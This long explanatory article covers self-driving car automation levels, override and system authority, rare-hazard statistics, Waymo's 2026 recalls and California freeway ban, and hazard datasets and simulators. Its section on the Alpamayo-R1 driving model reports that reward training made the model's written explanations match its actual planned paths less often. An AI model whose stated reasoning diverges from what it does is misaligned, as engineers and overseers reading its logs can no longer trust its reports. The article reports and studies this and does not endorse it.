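# Self-driving systems and rare hazards: human override versus system authority

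## How a self-driving system is built and who is driving at each level

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers a car and controls its speed for part or all of a journey. Some systems work only while a person watches the road. Others do all the driving on certain roads and alert a person to take over when they reach their limits, and a few run in taxis with nobody at the wheel. Engineers train much of the software on recorded and simulated driving, but no amount of this data covers every situation that cars encounter, and some of the missing situations are dangerous. Carmakers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether an attentive human or the system should have final authority over the car in those situations.

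Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a city freeway at night, towards an exit ramp that a road crew shut an hour ago. The crew has set out cones at an odd angle, and a worker is waving traffic onto the hard shoulder. The car's map still marks the ramp as open, and its training data contain no scene laid out like this one. The cones are 280 metres ahead, about ten seconds away. In a car that needs constant supervision, the driver has been watching the road and can brake and steer around the cones. In a car that drives itself until it reaches a limit, a chime sounds, and a driver who was reading email has to look up, make sense of the cones and take the wheel. In a driverless taxi, the software has to slow down or stop by itself, and a person in a control centre may then send it a path past the crew. In a similar real case, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled thousands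 of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

### The driving loop

All such systems repeat the same loop many times a second, starting with sensing. Cameras record colour and texture, radar measures distance and relative speed, and lidar measures shape by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The self-driving version of the Arcfox Alpha S, made by the Chinese carmaker BAIC, has 34 sensors, including three lidars, according to the motoring blog 轮胎上的印迹 (2026), in *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布*.

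Perception turns these measurements into a description of the surroundings: a cone here, a person there, the edge of the lane, the space that is free to drive in. Prediction estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then selects a trajectory, meaning a sequence of positions and speeds for the car itself. A common method is to generate many candidate trajectories and give each one a cost, for instance

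cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule-breaking + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × lost progress

and to pick the cheapest. Engineers set the weights w₁ to w₄ by hand or fit them to human driving. Actuation converts the chosen trajectory into a steering angle, motor torque and brake pressure. The sensors measure the result and the loop begins again. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres in each second of this.

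An early error in the loop carries through to the later steps, which can work properly but still rely on a wrong description of the scene. Suppose perception labels the worker at the ramp as an ordinary pedestrian and misses the hand signal. The prediction step then correctly forecasts that the worker will stand still, and the planner selects the ramp, which is open on the map, as the best route.

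Engineers can build the loop in two ways. In a modular design, separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning, and each passes a readable result to the next. After a failure, an engineer can use the log to find which step misclassified the worker as an ordinary pedestrian. However, each handoff loses information. If perception has no category for a person directing traffic, that person's gestures never reach the planner.

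An end-to-end design puts a single neural network in place of the chain. Sensor data x go in and a trajectory τ comes out:

τ = f(x; θ)

where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. In the simplest kind of training, engineers take a large number of recorded situations and adjust θ until the average gap between τ and the path that the human driver took is as small as they can make it. Nobody has to define a category for the waving worker. With enough such workers in the recordings, the network can learn to follow the gesture anyway. With very few, it may produce a smooth trajectory straight into the cones, and there is no list of objects in which an engineer could look for the mistake.

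Many designs fall between modular and end-to-end. Engineers can train a whole network at once and still have it output a list of objects, or they can add hand-written checks that reject any trajectory ending in a collision. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the trade outlet 快科技, describes a general move from explicitly programmed assistance to end-to-end models but gives no figures for its extent. The architecture doesn't determine who is driving, because a carmaker can have a human supervise either kind of system or leave the human out.

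### Who watches the road and who acts

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association, which calls everything in the loop the dynamic driving task. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) divides the task into steering, speed control, monitoring of the surroundings, response to objects and events, manoeuvre planning, and signalling to others with lights or horn. The task does not include choosing the destination. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a technically equivalent text, is the source of the levels that appear in car advertisements and news stories. Knowing who watches the road while the system is on, and who acts when the system cannot continue, is enough to tell the levels apart.

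| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary interventions only | Human | Human |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Human | Human |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steering and speed | Human | Human, without waiting for a request |
| 3 (conditional automation) | All the driving, within set conditions | System | Human, on request |
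| 4 (driverless operation) | All the driving, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | All the driving, without set conditions | System | System |

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which engineers designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. For that system, the closed ramp lies outside the domain. In another example, a Level 4 car meets unannounced roadworks inside its domain. Rare hazards can occur inside a domain because it is defined in advance and a road crew can change the road later. The limits of a domain can also be imprecise. A Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines may use the map and the car ahead to continue through a short gap, and prompt the human to take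 over only when the lines stay hidden for longer.

That signal is the takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"). It tells the person in the driver's seat to resume driving, and a Level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds after issuing it. Before the request, the person need not monitor anything but must be what SAE calls receptive. SAE compares this to noticing and responding to a fire alarm without having listened for it. The person must also respond to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. Several seconds may not always be enough, since Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that takeover times vary greatly between drivers and situations.

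A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a safe stop when the system cannot continue. The car might leave the freeway and return to the depot, or it might just stop in its lane. A Level 4 system must always be able to perform one. A Level 3 system may manage it in some places, such as where there is an empty hard shoulder, but SAE does not require it to succeed everywhere. If the driver ignores a takeover request for too long, a separate vehicle function may stop the car in its path. A car stopped in a traffic lane can still be hit. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, covers two crashes in which Fords under partial automation ran into stationary cars. The three people who died were the drivers of cars standing in a freeway lane.

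The levels describe what designers expect the human and the system to do, regardless of what either actually does. Someone who stops watching the road under Level 2 is still the driver, though a negligent one. The numbers also don't rank systems by quality. SAE calls them "nominal rather than ordinal", and Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that most people ignore this. Experts also get the boundaries wrong. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, while SAE excludes it from driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. The public is more confused. In a survey the paper cites, 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 car had reached the European market.

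SAE International has not replaced the April 2021 edition. A successor to the ISO/SAE text has been in development since August 2023, and in autumn 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE edition as "Current, Under Review".

### A supervising driver, a driver on call, or no driver

Three categories, rather than six levels, are enough to describe who handles a rare hazard. Kim and colleagues describe a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute that sorts driving into assisted, automated and autonomous modes according to what the user has to do. A product for each mode was on the road in late 2026.

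In partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a supervising driver watches the road and corrects it without waiting for a prompt. This is by far the most common arrangement. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 functions by July 2026, according to an official quoted in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, a current example, drives from point to point under constant supervision. King (2026) reviewed it in November in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* and liked the way drivers can nudge the car through spots that would defeat other systems. The system is labeled "Level 2++", which is not an SAE level, and a person must still watch the road.

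In a Level 3 car such as the Arcfox Alpha S, the driver may look away but must take over when the system alerts them to do so. China's industry ministry approved the car in December 2025 as one of the country's first two Level 3 models, and a pilot fleet started in January 2026 on set routes, including the Beijing Daxing Airport Expressway. Xinhua reports that the fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October. That is a small distance for judging safety, and a pilot on selected roads is still some way short of general use on all roads.

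Carmakers in Europe are pulling back from this arrangement. BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series and blames weak demand, though development continues, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes has also pulled back, Autohaus reports in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Analysts cited by 快科技 point to the cost of systems that work on few roads and that owners can seldom use. Chinese firms are still pushing ahead. In December 2026 BYD obtained a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

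When a car has no driver, the system must handle problems itself or stop. Waymo's robotaxis operate this way, although the company had paused all its freeway driving in the United States by late November 2026, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. People can still be involved from a distance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends advice or permission while the car keeps driving itself. In SAE's roadworks example, that person supplies a new path around the construction. In remote driving, a distant human steers and brakes in real time and can overrule the software.

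The worker waving at the ramp is a problem especially for the last two arrangements. Draft UN guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation*, calls for automated systems to detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents, including instructions to avoid a particular road. Manufacturers may comply by having the car hand control to a driver on call, if it has one, by relying on remote help, or by letting the agent drive the car.

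### Able to act, in command, responsible

People debating self-driving cars often conflate the questions of who is able to act, whose command prevails, and who is responsible. The answers can differ even in the same car at the same moment.

A person's ability to intervene depends on attention, time and working controls. In one of the Ford crashes, in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, the driver was behind the wheel with every control in reach. The NTSB found that the driver was distracted by the infotainment system and relied too much on the automation. The car hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, with no recorded braking or steering by the driver or the system. Other people may see a hazard clearly but lack the controls to respond, such as a passenger in the back of a robotaxi, who has no brake pedal, or a remote assistant who can only advise.

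The system's design determines whose command prevails. An override is a human input that prevails over the system's command, whether or not the system stays on. Disengagement is the switch from automated to manual driving, and either the human or the system can start it. The two often happen together, as when a driver brakes and the system turns off, but either can happen alone. A driver can override the system without disengaging it by briefly pressing the accelerator while the system keeps steering. Disengagement happens without an override when a failed camera makes a lane-centring function shut itself off.

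System authority is the opposite design, in which the system's command prevails over a conflicting human input. SAE's scheme allows this. A Level 4 car need not let anyone on board take over during an emergency, and its designers may block the attempt in order to reduce the risk of a crash. A buyer therefore can't tell from the level alone which command prevails, because two Level 4 cars with identical software could have opposite rules about whether a person can override the system with the steering wheel.

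Engineering terms do not determine who is legally or morally responsible. SAE itself warns that "driver" and "operator" may mean something different in law. For partial automation, the NTSB describes the driver as fully responsible for driving. Under conditional automation, some of the responsibility passes to the vehicle's side while the system drives, which 快科技 gives as a reason for the high testing costs and legal risks that carmakers face. BSI's *User in charge* (2020) defines a separate British term for a human who is qualified to drive and in a position to operate the controls, but who is not controlling the vehicle. In research that Kim and colleagues cite, drivers felt less responsible for safe driving when a system's name contained "auto" rather than "assist".

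In June 2026, a driver in Katy, Texas, was using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a partial automation system, on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car struck a house at more than 70 mph and killed an occupant. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. As in San Antonio, the human was responsible for the driving. But the Katy driver gave a command and the car obeyed it, whereas a rule that the human's command prevails made no difference in San Antonio because the driver gave none.

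## Why rare hazards defeat training data

Whether the human or the system has final authority would matter much less if the software could handle everything it met on the road. Training data can't guarantee that, mainly because dangerous situations form what engineers call a long tail. There are very many kinds, and each is improbable, but together they occur often.

### One hazard every 100,000 miles

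Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each kind once per billion miles on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait 100,000 years for any particular one. But the rates add up:

10,000 kinds × 1 per 1,000,000,000 miles = 1 hazard per 100,000 miles

The same driver therefore meets a hazard of some kind about once a decade.

Now suppose a company drives 100 million miles to collect training data. Its cars record about 1,000 hazards, which sounds like plenty. For any one kind, however, the expected number of encounters is only 0.1. If encounters happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of meeting that kind at least once is

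1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

The recordings therefore contain about 950 of the 10,000 kinds, or 9.5%, and nearly all of those appear only once.

If the engineers then fix every kind of hazard they have recorded, perfectly and permanently, the other 9,050 kinds still turn up as often as before. The roughly 950 fixes remove less than a tenth of the risk, so the car meets an unsolved hazard every 110,500 miles instead of every 100,000.

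| Miles driven | Kinds met at least once | Miles between unsolved hazards after fixing every kind met |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 110,500 |
| 300 million | 25.9% | 135,000 |
| 1 billion | 63.2% | 272,000 |
| 3 billion | 95.0% | 2.0 million |
| 5 billion | 99.3% | 14.8 million |

In this model, a fleet that drives five billion miles has few kinds of hazard left to find. Progress is harder on real roads because fixes can fail or break something else, and new vehicles and road layouts create hazards that earlier driving could not have included.

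Real hazards also differ in frequency, which can make early progress misleading. Suppose the example also includes ten more common kinds, each met once per million miles, so that the car starts with one hazard every 50,000 miles. In the first 100 million miles, the car meets each of the ten about a hundred times. Fixing them, along with the 950 rare kinds, more than doubles the distance between hazards, to 110,500 miles. The next 100 million miles raise it only to about 122,000. A developer who extrapolated from the first stage would greatly overestimate the improvement in the second.

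Nobody knows the true number of kinds of hazard or their rates, but a fleet's log can be used to estimate the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of hazards seen. In the original example, about 905 of the 1,000 recorded hazards are the only one of their kind, so the chance is about 90%. The estimate depends on which hazards someone decides to count as the same kind.

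Even when a rare hazard appears in the training data, it has little influence on training, because training minimises the average error. Suppose one recorded scene in a million shows a rare hazard, and the network's error on that scene is 100 times its usual error. Reducing that error to the usual level would lower the average error by only about 0.01%, so a network can score very well and still handle the scene badly. Engineers can give rare scenes extra weight or repeat them many times during training, but they have to find the scenes first. Simulation has a similar limit, because engineers usually have to think of a hazard before they can simulate it.

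### Proving that a rate is low

Testing runs into the same scarcity. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and they have driven n miles without one. If the true rate were λ per mile, the probability of such a clean record would be

P(no events in n miles) = e^(−λn)

To rule out a rate of λ with 95% confidence, the company needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

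e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05

λn ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3

n ≥ 3/λ

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If λ is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the company needs to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If one happens, it needs about 474 million miles in total.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. Based on the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to do this. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on the market.

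The fleet size in that calculation is now out of date. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at 4,488 cars, which would cover 300 million miles in about 16 weeks at RAND's speed and hours. It is harder to meet the condition that the rate stays constant. A developer that changes its software every few weeks, or moves onto new roads, has to argue that the earlier miles still count. A low overall rate can also hide a rare hazard that the cars get wrong every time.

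### What the datasets contain

Researchers have begun to collect rare cases deliberately. *SearchAD* (2026) combines more than 423,000 images from 11 established driving datasets. Over eight months, annotators drew more than 513,000 boxes around examples of 90 rare categories. Engineers can use the collection to test tools that search a large archive for scenes matching a phrase or sample picture. These tools are useful because a company may already have recorded a hazard without knowing where the footage is.

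The dataset averages about 5,700 boxes per category, but that figure overstates the count for the rarest categories because the dataset has a long tail of its own. The number of boxes can also exceed the number of encounters, since driving datasets often include many frames from one drive, and a single odd object can account for many boxes. The 90 categories are also far fewer than the 10,000 kinds in the example, and each is something a person had already thought to list.

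*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), a study of how driving models lose knowledge during fine-tuning, merges 14 datasets with language descriptions into a collection on the order of a million questions and answers. Terms with extremely low counts include "ship", "geese" and "police officer". Police officers are a common sight on the road, so a hazard can be nearly absent from the data without being rare in traffic. Even after the merger there were too few rare scenes, and the researchers had to add another source.

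Collecting such scenes by driving around is slow. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a dataset that took two years to record. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenes, or two and a half hours of driving, and only half of the scenes are for training. The researchers looked for bad weather, road closures and accidents, but they also counted conditions that were merely uncommon in the recordings, such as overtaking, changing lanes and driving at night (88% of the scenes took place by day). None of these is a rare hazard, so a good score on a "long-tail" test may reflect competence at night driving more than any ability to cope with a strange road closure.

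### Objects, behaviour and meaning

More training images help most when the hazard is an unfamiliar object. The perception system may have no category for a boat that has fallen off its trailer, or may assign it the wrong one. The car can avoid the boat without identifying it, because lidar measures its shape and position and the planner can treat it as a solid obstacle.

Unfamiliar behaviour is harder to capture in pictures. In a rolling roadblock, which Californians call a traffic break, a police car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it, for example so that a crew can clear debris further on. Even if a perception system labels the police car correctly, a prediction system can get its path wrong, because police cars rarely drive like that. If the software predicts that the police car will continue into the next lane, the lane the car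 has just left looks free.

Sometimes every object in a scene is familiar and behaves normally, but one of them no longer has its usual meaning. When an officer waves traffic through a red light, drivers must ignore the light, even though it is working properly and the training data contain plenty of red lights. Similarly, a row of cones can close a lane without altering the asphalt or the painted lines. Such scenes are difficult for methods that detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning sensor data that differ in kind from the training data, because each part of the scene may look ordinary.

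In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting a rolling roadblock for the first time after moving to California. Hogan was confused, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car, reasoning that an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want other drivers to race. The anecdote illustrates how a person with no previous examples can work out what to do from what the officer is probably trying to achieve, though one driver's memory doesn't show how well people do in general.

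Hogan also lists problems that more pictures would not solve. The car might lose sight of the officer. The person waving might not be an officer, or the detour might lead to a road the car isn't allowed to use. In each case the software has to judge whether an instruction is valid, how long it lasts, and what to do if it conflicts with another rule.

### Waymo's floods and construction zones

Waymo had several of these failures in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describes the defect as a risk that the cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The car had detected the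 danger but responded wrongly, so training on more pictures of floods would not necessarily have corrected the failure.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which in effect narrowed their operational design domain. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the form on 6 May, so the changes had made the cars less likely to meet deep water but had not improved how they responded to it.

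The same month, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make the cars better at identifying closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars drove between the cones marking a closure in the San Francisco Bay Area and entered lanes under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars in that area, told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble started near a merge.

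In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception fault, whereas recognising it and entering anyway to avoid something else is a fault in the car's priorities, much as if its planner gave too little weight to the danger of entering the zone.

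Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driverless freeway travel. It began installing new software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless-capable car by 29 June. The update improved recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone anyway.

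### The autumn closures and the freeway ban

These changes did not end the problem. Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 6 November Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones. Rivers and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, both report this from the filing.

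In one of the autumn incidents, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A spokesperson for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, dated it to 5 November in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week. That would fit the three entries of 9 November better, so some coverage may have treated two separate events as one.

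Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers adds that the car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. A crew working further ahead would have relied on the traffic break to keep the road clear.

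The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November, in an order made public on 17 November. The order covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Jonathan Groveman, the department's spokesman, told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He noted that the entries had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban stays until Waymo shows that its corrective action has worked. Potter reports that the department has set no timetable and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

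California's order applies only in California, but Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways everywhere. The company told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it was restricting freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". Freeway rides stopped in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

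On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a fix for that problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), although some coverage describes a software update as the remedy for both recalls. The cars will stay off freeways until the fix is ready.

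The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car could evidently recognise and follow the instruction, but did not treat it as still in force once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had finished updating the software for this recall by 6 November.

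Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents, which is somewhat reassuring, but eleven is a very small sample. Even if the incidents were independent, zero collisions in eleven would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision risk of up to about 24% per incident. That is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower. But construction zones contain people on foot and heavy equipment, so nobody can learn how dangerous these entries are by waiting for more of them.

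The incidents may be examples of the long tail. "Construction zone" covers many arrangements of signs, cones and machinery, and a fix for one may do little for another. But closed lanes are common on freeways, so Waymo may simply have failed to fix a known fault. Incident counts can't show which explanation is right, because they leave out how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after the June update and how many closures they handled correctly. The company's claim to have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers doesn't settle the question either, since an overall rate can be low while one hazard remains unsolved.

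Waymo's cars have also mishandled school buses, which are familiar objects. In December 2025 Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The affected cars had already received new software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new software had fixed the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation took place after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

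Shared software also makes these failures occur in groups. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. Human drivers make mistakes too, but not because of shared software. Calculations such as the rule of three assume independent events, so they overstate how much we can learn from a fleet's miles when many of its cars pass the same spot under the same conditions. But shared software also lets an engineer correct thousands of cars within days, as Waymo did in June.

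Keeping the cars off freeways works faster than any of these repairs, but it makes journeys slower and requires knowing beforehand where the hazard will be. Waymo can use a forecast to avoid likely floods and a map to avoid freeways. Neither helps much when a police officer steps into a junction on an ordinary street and starts directing traffic.

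## How a system detects an unfamiliar situation and what it does next

When a hazard appears without warning, the car has to rely on its engineers' preparation and on what its software can work out on the spot. Engineers prepare by finding or inventing rare scenes in advance. They will always miss some, so the car also needs a way to detect unfamiliar scenes and respond to them safely.

### Listing hazards in advance

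Engineers can identify some hazards without first recording them, by combining words. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) presents one such method, called GOBI, which starts with a structured list of things that can be on or near a road, such as trailers, traffic lights and manholes. An analyst combines each item with "guidewords" such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" or "exploding", and discards the combinations that make no sense. Even an unlikely-sounding combination such as "exploding manhole" can describe a real hazard. New York City's fire department sent crews out for manhole explosions nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018.

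For each remaining hazard, the analyst writes down its causes, effects, warning signs and the right response. For example, smoke sometimes rises from a manhole cover for minutes before an explosion, so a car should keep its distance from a smoking one. The analyst then looks online for real footage of the hazard, which often reveals others that were not on the list. The method is meant to help people think of hazards systematically, and the first pass through its guidewords, with help from GPT-4 and GPT-5, produced about 100. The footage brought the total to 347, so it supplied more than two thirds of the catalogue. The hazards are illustrated with 893 videos and 344 images.

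The catalogue does not show how often each hazard occurs. Most of the footage comes from the United States and Canada, and people upload what they find striking. Clips of someone riding on the outside of a moving car are easier to find than clips of an earthquake striking as a car crosses a bridge.

Hazards can also occur together. In under four seconds of dashcam footage of a truck's tyre bursting near Burlington, Ontario, Czarnecki marks eleven hazards, including a dust cloud, a detached vehicle part and a truck veering into oncoming traffic. A list of 347 hazards has about 60,000 possible pairs, far too many to analyse one by one. Czarnecki suggests that an automated car should handle any foreseeable hazard at least as safely as a skilled, alert human could. Current systems would probably struggle to meet that standard for many of the listed hazards, but the study did not test any system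 on them.

### Searching fleet logs

Companies can also search their own recordings, often for signs of trouble such as hard braking or a test driver taking the wheel. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader search at Waymo. Rules pick out scenes such as a closure that changes the car's route or a uniformed person directing traffic, and Google's Gemini model searches for unusual objects.

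The automated search selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of recent driving, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then threw out 70% of the selection because it wasn't unusual enough, leaving about 0.03% of the original miles. Waymo used this method to build a public dataset of 4,021 driving segments, with 2,037 for training and the rest for validation and testing.

The rules depend on labels that Waymo's software attached to the recordings. If the software never detected an object, a rule that searches for that object will miss it. Gemini may find some of these cases in the images, but someone still has to think of what to search for.

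The dataset also comes with an unusual scoring method. In a rare situation there may be several good ways to drive, so a model shouldn't lose marks just because it did something different from the recorded driver. For each scene, human raters choose three possible five-second paths and mark each out of ten. They take off two points for a major fault, such as an unsafe move or a slow reaction, and one for a minor fault such as needless braking. A model's score against each path is

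score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

where s is the raters' mark and r is the model's distance from the path divided by the distance allowed. At higher speeds, the allowance after five seconds is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways. A model inside the allowance gets the full mark. At twice the allowance it would get a tenth of the mark, except that the lowest possible score is 4. The model keeps its best score from the three paths, averaged over two points in time.

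Poutine, the best model that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail, scored 7.986, while a much simpler model scored 7.543. Training on the rare scenes raised a baseline model's score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal test.

These averages are hard to interpret because of the minimum score. A model that chose a perfect path in two thirds of the scenes and a wrong turn in the other third would average 8, and so would a model whose paths were all slightly flawed. No car drives the chosen path in this test, so the score also can't show whether a small early error would grow into a crash.

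### Simulating rare scenes

Engineers can use simulation to test what happens after the system makes a plan, including in scenes that no car has recorded. A learned world model is a neural network that takes driving video and a proposed movement of the car and generates what the cameras would record next. GAIA-2, a world model that the British company Wayve introduced in 2025, lets engineers specify conditions such as the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Engineers could use a world model to generate a flooded version of a familiar street, let the driving software react, and then generate the consequences of each reaction.

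A world model that generates driving video learns mostly from ordinary driving, so its training data may include very few floods. Its video can look convincing and still be wrong. If it shows a car driving through water that would stall a real one, software trained on that video learns to drive into floods, and software that already does so passes tests that use the video.

A more cautious method stays close to real recordings. AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would have recorded from a slightly different position. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does, so a pedestrian who would have jumped back keeps walking. NVIDIA also excludes any event in which the car strayed more than four metres from its original path, to limit errors in the rendered images.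 Four metres is about the width of a lane, so the simulator is least useful for the large swerves that a rare hazard can require.

### Driving models that reason in language

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that NVIDIA tested in AlpaSim. The model's inputs are images from two front cameras, the car's recent movements and, optionally, a route instruction. It first writes a few sentences about what the car will do and why, then outputs a path for about the next six seconds. The model is trained on a great deal of text and images in the hope that it can apply general knowledge to a scene missing from its driving data, much as a driver who has never seen a rolling roadblock can guess what the police want.

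The researchers drew on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and used 700,000 video segments with explanations attached. Each explanation had to link a driving decision to something visible at the time. Earlier datasets often contained vague advice to be cautious, or explanations based on events the driver could not yet have seen.

On a set of difficult scenes, the model's path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a version that produced only a path. The improvement on more ordinary scenes was smaller, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. Both results count only the best of six attempts at each scene, chosen with knowledge of what the human did, whereas a car on the road has to commit to one path without that knowledge.

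The researchers also ran the model through 75 difficult scenarios in AlpaSim. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, down from 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so this may be chance. When the researchers left out encounters that were not the car's fault, the distance between events barely changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 km. The model seems better at staying on the road, but the simulation gives little evidence that it is better at avoiding other road users.

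Writing the explanation takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each decision. A car at 100 km/h travels about two metres in those 70 milliseconds, which is a small drawback if the explanation improves the decision.

The system's explanation can be wrong. In one example, an early version of the model approached a construction site and described an ordinary drive behind a red car, without mentioning the barriers. The researchers then trained it further by rewarding explanations that a second AI model graded highly. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the explanations matched the car's planned movement less often, with the matching score falling from 0.62 to 0.53.

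A further reward for matching raised the score to 0.85. Adding a penalty for unsafe paths lowered it to 0.83 but cut close encounters to 3.7%, from 6.9% before any of this extra training. About one explanation in six still failed *Alpamayo-R1*'s matching test. The paper that introduced the KITScenes LongTail dataset states the same problem in its title, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. An engineer who reads "slowing for the cones" in a log therefore still has to check whether the car slowed.

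### Noticing an unfamiliar scene on the road

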